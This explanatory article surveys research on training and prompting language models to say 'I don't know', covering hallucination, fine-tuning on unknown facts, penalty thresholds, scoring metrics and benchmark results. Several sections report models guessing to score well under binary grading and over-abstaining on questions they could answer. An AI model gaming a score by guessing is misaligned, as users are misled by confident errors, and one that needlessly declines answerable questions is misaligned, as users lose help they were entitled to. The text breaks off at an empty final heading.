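# Training Language Models to Say "I Don't Know"

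## What the training is meant to change

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. People use these models to answer questions, but the models often give an answer even when they don't have the correct one. Abstention training is meant to make them reply "I don't know" in those cases.

Practically any model can name the capital of France, a fact that appears very often in its training text. The birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, appears there rarely if at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

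A reply to a question like these is correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the share of each for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on correct answers because it answers nearly everything, but it gives about three wrong answers for each correct one. Abstention training aims for results like those in the upper row. It doesn't teach the model new facts. Ideally, it replaces wrong answers with abstentions and leaves the correct ones alone, but it can also cause over-abstention, where the model says "I don't know" to a question it would have answered correctly.

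Among the newest models, the one that answers the most questions correctly is not the one that guesses least. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A hallucination is a plausible false statement, and the rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

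### What counts as abstention

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because it is harmful or forbidden, such as a request to explain how to culture a pathogen. The model may well know the answer. DeepLearning.AI describes a current example in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's classifiers screen every prompt for Claude Fable 5, and if one touches on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, the system refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. Flagged prompts never reach Claude Fable 5, so its knowledge doesn't affect the decision. Papers often use "refusal" both for safety refusals and for cases where a model says it doesn't know. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups both under "abstention", which it examines from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. The difference matters when counting abstentions,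 because a refused chemistry question isn't evidence of whether the model can tell what it knows.

Some questions have no answer, such as those that ask about an invented animal or assume a relation between two people that never existed. The question of Kalai's birthday does have an answer, and a model that had learned more might know it. Models can apparently spot unanswerable questions much more easily than gaps in their own knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, abstained on 57% of questions with a false premise and 44% of questions about made-up concepts. When asked for biographies of 500 real people, it abstained on only four, and Wikipedia supported only 36% of the claims in the rest.

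### What each stage of training teaches about guessing

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Sentences about birthdays contain dates, so a model that fits the text well will supply a date even for a rarely mentioned person, whose birthday can't be inferred from patterns in the text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate by treating generation as at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid. They find that a model's generation error rate is at least about twice its classification error rate, minus some correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of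 birthdays wrong.

A pretrained model may continue a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur in real text (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). **Instruction tuning**, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on written examples of a request followed by a good response. Nearly all of those responses are answers, so the model learns to answer.

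In **preference optimization**, people or another model mark the better of two responses, and training makes that response more probable and the other less probable. The effect on guessing depends on which responses the judges prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an older method that uses such comparisons to train a scorer, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect as still debated. In 2023, one reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT models hallucinated more after that step than after instruction tuning alone, and another replied that this held only for the largest model. A newer result suggests the opposite effect. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 500 biographies. It abstained on 9 after instruction tuning and on 200 after preference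 optimization.

**Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own responses, scores each one, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. OLMo 3's abstentions rose from 200 to 229 in this stage. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning for complex reasoning has amplified hallucination. The two observations are compatible because the effect depends on how responses are scored. If abstentions and errors both score zero, the model loses nothing by guessing.

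### Training on answers the model does not have

The main argument for abstention training starts from a flaw in instruction tuning. Leo Gao (2021) noted in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that the human who writes a demonstration may know more than the model that learns to imitate it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, built on this point in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarized as using imitation to teach patterns of behaviour and reinforcement learning to teach their limits. Goldberg set out the full argument.

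Suppose the training data include the question about Kalai's birthday and the correct date, which an annotator looked up. If the model already knows the date, training strengthens the path from the question to the stored fact, and may make other stored facts easier to reach too. If the model doesn't know the date, training still pushes it to give that date. It may memorise this one pair, which does no harm but little good, or it may learn more generally to answer birthday questions with a plausible date. The trainer cannot tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

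One of Goldberg's readers fairly asked why the model would not simply learn the new fact, since fine-tuning that updates all the weights resembles more pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, and questions from templates such as "Where is [place] located?". Before any fine-tuning, they asked the model each question using ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question. If none was correct, they classed the fact as Unknown. They sorted the remaining facts by whether the model's most probable answer was always, sometimes or never correct. For facts in the last group, the model was right only in an occasional random sample. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples, varying the share of Unknown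 facts.

The model did learn the new facts, slowly and at a price. When the researchers stopped training at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, most Unknown examples remained unlearned and did hardly any damage. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training example. With a training set of Unknown facts only, accuracy on fresh questions fell between those two points from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on facts the original model had always got right it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple linear fit described the runs well (R² = 0.86):

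accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

So learning an Unknown example hurt the model's performance about as much as learning a known one helped it. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

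As a possible remedy, researchers also took a training set in which half the facts were Unknown and replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, in line with R-Tuning, an earlier method that uses the same relabelling. But the model now answered only 58.7% of questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. For many uses, the drop in wrong answers is worth the loss of some correct ones.

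This experiment supports the argument less well than its frequent citation suggests. It covered a single model and measured the loss of facts the model already had, whereas a habit of answering whether or not it knows would show most directly on facts the model lacks. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a hint of such a habit. They taught a small model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and birth year. When every training fact for one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people whose details the model had learned beforehand. Accuracy on the other attributes fell less. The model's attention to the person's name had weakened, so its answers depended more on the surrounding wording.

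Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the original damage, a loss of about 15 percentage points on known facts, and then tested whether a habit of answering explains it. If it does, the form of the new names should make no difference. They invented places with either name-like names ("Bergadena") or random identifiers, and taught a model which country each was in. With a million new facts, training on the name-like places lowered accuracy on real ones by up to 39 points. Training on the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The model seems to lose old facts mainly because new ones with similar names overwrite them, a finding that weakens the earlier interpretation by Gekhman, a co-author of both papers. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether a model abstains on facts it lacks, so their results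 do not refute the argument itself, but they do remove some of its best-known evidence.

Becker and colleagues provided better evidence in August 2026. They split the responses in ordinary instruction-tuning data into single claims and checked whether Qwen 3 4B could recall each one before fine-tuning. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, that differed only in the claims inside the answers. The fine-tuned model abstained on 214 of the 500 biographies when it had already known all of those claims, on 13 when it had known half, and on 4 when it had known none. The 302 examples of "I don't know" had almost no effect on biographies when the answers beside them included claims the model didn't know. The argument predicts this result, which also fits the finding in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*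 (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) that replies to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the replies in unfamiliar training examples. However, the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the answers in the three sets differed somewhat in length. The version that abstained most also produced fewer supported claims, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the version with half the claims known.

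### Why each model needs its own labels

The same training example can be good for one model and bad for another. Training a model to give the correct date of Kalai's birthday is harmless if it has already learned the date, but otherwise teaches it to guess. If the target answer is "I don't know" instead, the example suits a model that hasn't learned the date but teaches one that has to over-abstain. Goldberg anticipated this problem for developers who train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model learns to make up answers when only the stronger model has learned the facts, and to abstain when only the stronger model lacks them.

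Models know different facts, so a fixed list of "unknown" questions cannot serve every model. Becker and colleagues therefore produced separate training data for each of their two base models. A fixed list does work for questions that nobody can answer, because the right reply is the same for every model, but training on those questions teaches a different lesson. Labels can also become outdated for a single model. In Gekhman's longest runs, fine-tuning made the model forget facts labeled as safely known.

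In practice, developers first decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, because this determines how sure the model should be before it answers. They then try a prompt, which takes almost no effort and shows how much remains for training to do. If too much remains, they find out which questions this particular model can answer, label the data to match, and train the model. Finally, they test it, and the tests must include subjects and question formats that the training didn't cover.

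## Choosing how sure the model must be before it answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being correct is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

An abstention earns 0, so answering pays when this expression is positive, which means when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call it Chow's threshold. With L = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, with L = 3 when it is more than 75% likely, and with L = 9 when it is more than 90% likely. A developer who starts from a threshold t can find the matching penalty as L = t ÷ (1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty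 of 2 next to a threshold of 0.75. That looks like a slip, since their formula gives 3.)

Some scoring rules give partial credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the threshold is again 0.75, so this is the L = 3 rule on a different scale. In general, L is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, divided by how much better a correct answer is than an abstention. Someone settling a bet about a film might choose L = 1, while a pharmacist checking a dose might want 9 or far more. Abstaining can also inconvenience the user, who may have to spend time looking elsewhere, and that lowers the threshold.

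### A worked example

For example, a model might have a 0.95 chance of answering each of the first 40 questions correctly, a 0.6 chance on each of the next 30, and a 0.1 chance on each of the last 30. The table shows the expected results if it answers all 100 questions, only the first 70, or only the first 40.

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
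| All 100 | 59 | 41 | 0 | **59** | 18 | −64 | −310 |
| First 70 | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | **42** | 14 | −70 |
| First 40 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | **32** | **20** |

At L = 0 the model should answer even the last 30 questions, because three correct guesses raise its score and the 27 errors carry no penalty. At L = 1 it should decline to answer that group, and at L = 3 it should also decline to answer the middle group, even though it would get most of those questions right.

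So the best policy at L = 3 includes a good deal of over-abstention. Of the 60 answers the model withholds, 21 would have been correct and 39 wrong. The chosen penalty may require some over-abstention, so seeing it after training is no sign that the training failed.

The example also assumes that the model can tell the three groups apart. A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence at least roughly separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. If the model instead assigned every answer the same 59% confidence, matching its overall accuracy, it would abstain on everything at L = 3 and score 0 instead of 32. At L = 1 it would answer everything and score 18 instead of 42.

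### Stating the penalty in the question

Most tests of language models use binary grading, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. This is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses scores higher.

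Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine graded each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Because developers compete on these tests, Kalai and colleagues want the existing benchmarks to change and expect little from another hallucination benchmark.

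One proposal is to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. Some exams for people, including India's JEE, already work this way, and the American SAT once did.

One objection is that any such number is arbitrary, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties based on real harm would be ideal, but consider them impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary or random threshold allows objective grading if the question includes it. The table above helps to explain why, since no row is best in every column. A model therefore has to compromise unless the question includes L,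 in which case it can use the best row for each column.

That reply assumes models can act on a number in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models do, but they suggest checking by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how many answers are correct and wrong at each. At a threshold of 0.9, for instance, no more than about a tenth of the answers should be wrong. They call this **behavioral calibration**, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

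Grading answers with only three outcomes is also crude. A date that is off by a day is penalized as much as one that is off by a century, and a biography with thirty true claims and one false one counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that three outcomes are still better than two. That seems right for short factual questions, but for long answers somebody still has to decide how many false claims make a response worse than no answer.

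Che and colleagues show that a training algorithm can end up applying a different penalty from the one the developer chose. Chow's rule describes when an ideal decision-maker should answer, but a model in training learns to do whatever its algorithm rewards. A sensible L is therefore necessary for good abstention training, but not sufficient.

Whether the makers of popular tests will adopt the remedy depends partly on incentives, which have shifted somewhat. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a general ranking of models called the Intelligence Index. According to a breakdown by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to correct answers on the company's factual test and 5% to avoiding wrong ones. A wrong guess therefore lowers a model's score on a ranking that developers care about. This is still much less than Kalai and colleagues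 asked for, which was an explicit penalty for wrong answers in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench.

### Reading the summary scores

Papers on abstention often combine the three rates into a single score, but the score varies from paper to paper. The next table applies five common scores to the same three policies.

| Questions answered | Correct minus wrong | Accuracy when answering | Hallucination rate | Rely score | Average precision |
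|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 18 | 59% | 100% | 59 | 0.91 |
| First 70 | 42 | 80% | 32% | 77 | 0.91 |
| First 40 | 36 | 95% | 3% | 62 | 0.91 |

**Correct minus wrong** is the L = 1 score, so it suits users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. However, very different models can get the same score. The bottom row scores 36 with 2 wrong answers, and a model that answered all 100 questions and got 68 right would also score 36, with 32 wrong. The zero point is also awkward, because a model that never answers gets 0. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more careful of the two models in the SimpleQA comparison, had 22% correct and 26% wrong, for a score of −4, so by this measure it would have done better to abstain every time.

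**Accuracy when answering** leaves out coverage. A model that answers a single question and gets it right scores 100%.

The **hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct, including abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 abstentions turns 30 of the abstentions into correct answers, its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though it still gives 10 wrong answers.

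The **Rely score** (short for reliability) is meant to balance caution and helpfulness. It adds the share of correct answers to the product of coverage and the abstention rate. For the middle row this gives 0.56 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.77, or 77 points. But the penalty it implies for wrong answers depends on how often the model already abstains. One more answer raises the score if its chance of being correct exceeds 1 minus twice the abstention rate. At an abstention rate of 10% the chance must exceed 0.8, and at 40% it must exceed 0.2. Once the model abstains on more than half of the questions, even an answer that is certain to be wrong raises the score. Readers therefore can't tell from a gain in Rely whether the model has become better at choosing what to answer.

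**Average precision** measures how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The evaluator collects an answer and a confidence for every question and ranks the answers from most to least confident. For each correct answer, the evaluator calculates what share of the answers ranked at or above it are correct. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and a score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. It is a good measure of whether the model can tell its groups of questions apart, but it ignores where the model stops answering. All three policies score about 0.91 because they use the same ranking.

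Any paper on abstention should therefore report the correct, wrong and abstention rates. Readers can use these to calculate the score for their own L, which they can't do from a summary score alone. The three rates don't measure over-abstention, because they don't include what the model would have answered when it abstained. To measure it, the evaluator has to make the model answer the questions it declined.

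### Where released models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful public comparison. Its test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without search or other tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers count as 0. The prompt doesn't state that the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so a model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues object to leaving the penalty unstated.

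In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points. It got 36% of the questions right, compared with 39% each for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models get more facts right but don't consistently hallucinate less.

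A model can still raise its score just by answering more questions correctly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points by getting 14 percentage points more questions right than Grok 4. That puts it at about 53% correct and 40% wrong. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 later ranked first on both the overall score and correct answers, but only 15th on avoiding wrong answers.

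By 1 November 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the best score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had that score, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and that Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% correctly, answered about 22% wrongly.

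Which of these two models is better depends on L. With no penalty for errors (L = 0), Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. At L = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. They tie at about L = 0.5, so anyone who minds a wrong answer more than half as much as they value a correct one should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon on questions like these. Anthropic's classifiers can pass some of Claude Fable 5.1's questions to another model, so its scores may partly reflect that model's answers.

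Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, its internal set of difficult factual questions. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, according to a summary by hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which leaves 27% wrong. Its score is 33 at L = 1 but about −21 at L = 3, below the zero it would have scored by never answering.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, or 57 on the usual scale. This is higher than the 46 for Fable 5.1, probably in part because the card came out in September, before Artificial Analysis made the test harder. Mythos 5 scores slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, but the difference is within the margin of error. Taken at face value, it means the newer model added slightly more wrong answers than correct ones,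 which makes little difference at L = 1 but makes the model worse for a user with L = 3.

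## What prompting achieves without training

A developer can ask a model to abstain without training it. The prompt can permit the model to say "I don't know", state a penalty for wrong answers or a confidence threshold, or include example questions with suitable replies. The developer can also use a second prompt to ask the model whether its answer is correct.

### Four ways to ask

One sentence in a prompt can give a model permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain, but the effect depends heavily on the model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this permission on PopQA, a set of questions that leans towards obscure facts. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. The researchers then made the models guess on every question they had declined. The guesses showed that, by declining, GPT-5 mini had avoided 88% of its errors but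 also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

The next table works out GPT-5 mini's three rates from the published figures and scores them at two penalties, before rounding.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% | −6 | −110 |
| Permission | 23% | 6% | 71% | 16 | 3 |
| Stated payoffs | 36% | 20% | 44% | 16 | −24 |
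| Confidence cut-off | 38% | 18% | 44% | 20 | −16 |

The payoff prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. It also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as telling the truth. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 0.7, but only about 64% of the model's answers were correct, so it answered too often. For the confidence cut-off, the researchers ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the top 56%, to match the payoff prompt's coverage. Permission caused the most over-abstention but was the only method here to score above zero at L = 3.

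Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice of method. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B with two prompts that both offered a choice between answering, abstaining and a safety refusal. The model abstained on 11% of questions that had no supported answer when given the longer prompt, and on 73% when given the shorter one. Switching to the shorter prompt also lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 41.4% to 37.5%. The same switch barely changed the overall score of Qwen2.5-3B.

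Stating a penalty in the prompt is just as easy, but most models respond to it poorly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models of that time on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, telling them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either number.

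Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the confidence threshold in a prompt from the effect of the words around it. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. When prompted to abstain below a 75% chance of being correct, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, yet these models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average.

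Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four frontier models, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, each still scored worse than a model that never answers. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) combined several penalties with three styles of abstention instruction. Here too, according to Moon, the instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

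Worked examples make every request longer, and like training examples, they have to match what the particular model knows. Moon therefore chose the reply in each of eight examples by estimating whether the model would get the question right. This requires graded questions, which adds work.

Moon showed each model its own answer in a new chat, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "True". This takes a second call for every answer. Answering only when the raw probability was above 75% scored worse than never answering. After the probabilities were corrected using graded questions, a 50% cut-off let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct. A 75% cut-off let through 17%, of which 82% were correct, and a 90% cut-off let through 4%, of which 89% were correct. A developer can therefore adjust how often the model answers by changing the cut-off, which did not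 work when the threshold was stated in the prompt. However, corrections based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, worked badly on PopQA, whose questions are more obscure. The 75% cut-off again scored worse there than never answering.

### Do untrained models use their confidence?

A prompt can clearly change how often a model abstains, but it is less clear whether the model then abstains on the questions it is least sure about. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten with four answer options. The study left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

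In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability each model assigned to its choice and used separate questions to rescale it so that it roughly matched the model's accuracy. This gave them a measure of each model's confidence before abstention was mentioned.

In the second phase they added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and advised the model to play safe. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers modelled its decisions as

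P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty

Difficulty here is the share of 20 runs, with the options reshuffled, in which GPT-4o chose correctly. Answering and abstaining were equally likely (z = 0) at a confidence of about 77%. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In a fuller model that also included the question's topic, its wording, and how easily a search found relevant text, confidence had a standardized effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor.

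This is good evidence that confidence matters more than how the question looks, but confidence alone leaves most of the variation unexplained (pseudo-R² = 0.106). The abstentions also weren't very useful. GPT-4o went from 63.7% correct and 36.3% wrong to 30.0% correct and 13.4% wrong, so it lost about 34 correct answers for every 23 errors it avoided. Its score fell from 27 to 17 at L = 1 and rose from −45 to −10 at L = 3.

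The third phase changed the model's internal state. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which its preference was slight, all of which it had answered correctly. They subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without the vector. This rose to 66.5% when they subtracted the vector at its greatest strength, to lower confidence, and fell to 7.0% when they added it at its greatest strength, to raise confidence. Using a statistical breakdown, they attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

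The intervention shows that something in the hidden state causes abstention, but not that it is only confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by the probability of the abstention option, so the vector may also represent a general tendency to abstain. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the probability of choosing "abstain" is very close to the outcome it is meant to explain.

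In the last phase, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it fell below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The standardized effect was 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma hardly reacted to the prompt written for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

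### When the option itself produces abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic exercises in which the premises made a conclusion either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of these answerable exercises, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. On exercises where "Unknown" was the right label, the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

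Replacing the third answer option, "Unknown", with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could apparently answer about a third of these questions and guessed the rest.

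The choice to abstain was also stable. The researchers repeated each question the models had abstained on three times, and the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. If every draw had been independent, with the same chance of abstention on every question, this would have happened on only 8.2%. This rules out random noise but not uncertainty, because a model that is unsure about a question will probably still be unsure on the next draw.

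Some of these replies may not be abstentions. In a logic exercise, "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't determine the answer, which is itself an answer, and a wrong one on these exercises. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their choice, the explanations cited the exercise rather than the model's own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. This reading would also explain why a random word worked, since a third option next to "True" and "False" naturally suggests that the answer is undetermined. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect, with abstention rates of at most 7.4%.

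The two studies are compatible if the prompt mainly sets how often a model abstains and the model's confidence influences which questions it declines. In the formula above, a new option or a cautious instruction changes b₀, which moves the point where the model stops answering. The confidence term still affects which questions fall below that point. Ling and colleagues found some of this selection. Abstention rose with the number of steps an exercise required, and the models scored 66% on the exercises they declined, compared with 79% on the whole set. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the abstention rate depended on the set-up, ranging from 27% to 82% between models in the second phase.

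### Does training leave a disposition or a response to an instruction?

Training can achieve more than a prompt, but it doesn't always. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with penalties for wrong answers and cut its error rate on logic puzzles from about 15% to under 2%. Stating the penalties in the prompt had done almost nothing for much larger models, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Moon compared training and prompting on the same model, fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B to abstain below the confidence threshold in its prompt. At a threshold of 75%, which the training data did not include, the fine-tuned model did no better than the best of three prompts and scored about the same as never answering. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score from −5 to 9 points per 100 questions at L = 3, though in a single run.

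A trained model may still need a prompt that tells it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Wang and colleagues trained a model on questions that included some with no possible answer, and they included this instruction in only half of the training prompts. When they removed it from every prompt at test time, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. In their main experiments, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unanswerable mathematics problems from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%.

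One possible cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model writes. If the model never wrote "I don't know" without the instruction, it was never rewarded for doing so. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it wrote this without the instruction. They also describe only one such experiment, which used unanswerable questions rather than questions about facts the model lacked, so the result doesn't show that trained abstention always depends on an instruction.

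The model seems to have learned to abstain when told that it may. A more general disposition would also show up in conversations where nobody mentions abstaining. To tell which it learned, a researcher can ask the model the same questions before and after training, using the original instruction, a paraphrase, an unrelated instruction and no instruction. If the two versions differ only under the original instruction, the training taught a response to that wording. The test should also measure over-abstention, because a model that declines everything would otherwise appear to have the general disposition.

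With a 75% threshold in the prompt, Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3 answered 1% of the questions. When the unrelated instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" was added, it answered 93% to 94%, although the threshold was still there. The model was trained to answer whenever the prompt had no threshold, so its behavior was meant to depend partly on the prompt, but not on a request for short replies.

Checking which questions the model declines under each prompt is also useful, because an instruction may only switch abstention on, while the model's knowledge still determines when it abstains. Such a model could suit a developer who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit abstention instruction in the system prompt.

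### When a prompt is enough

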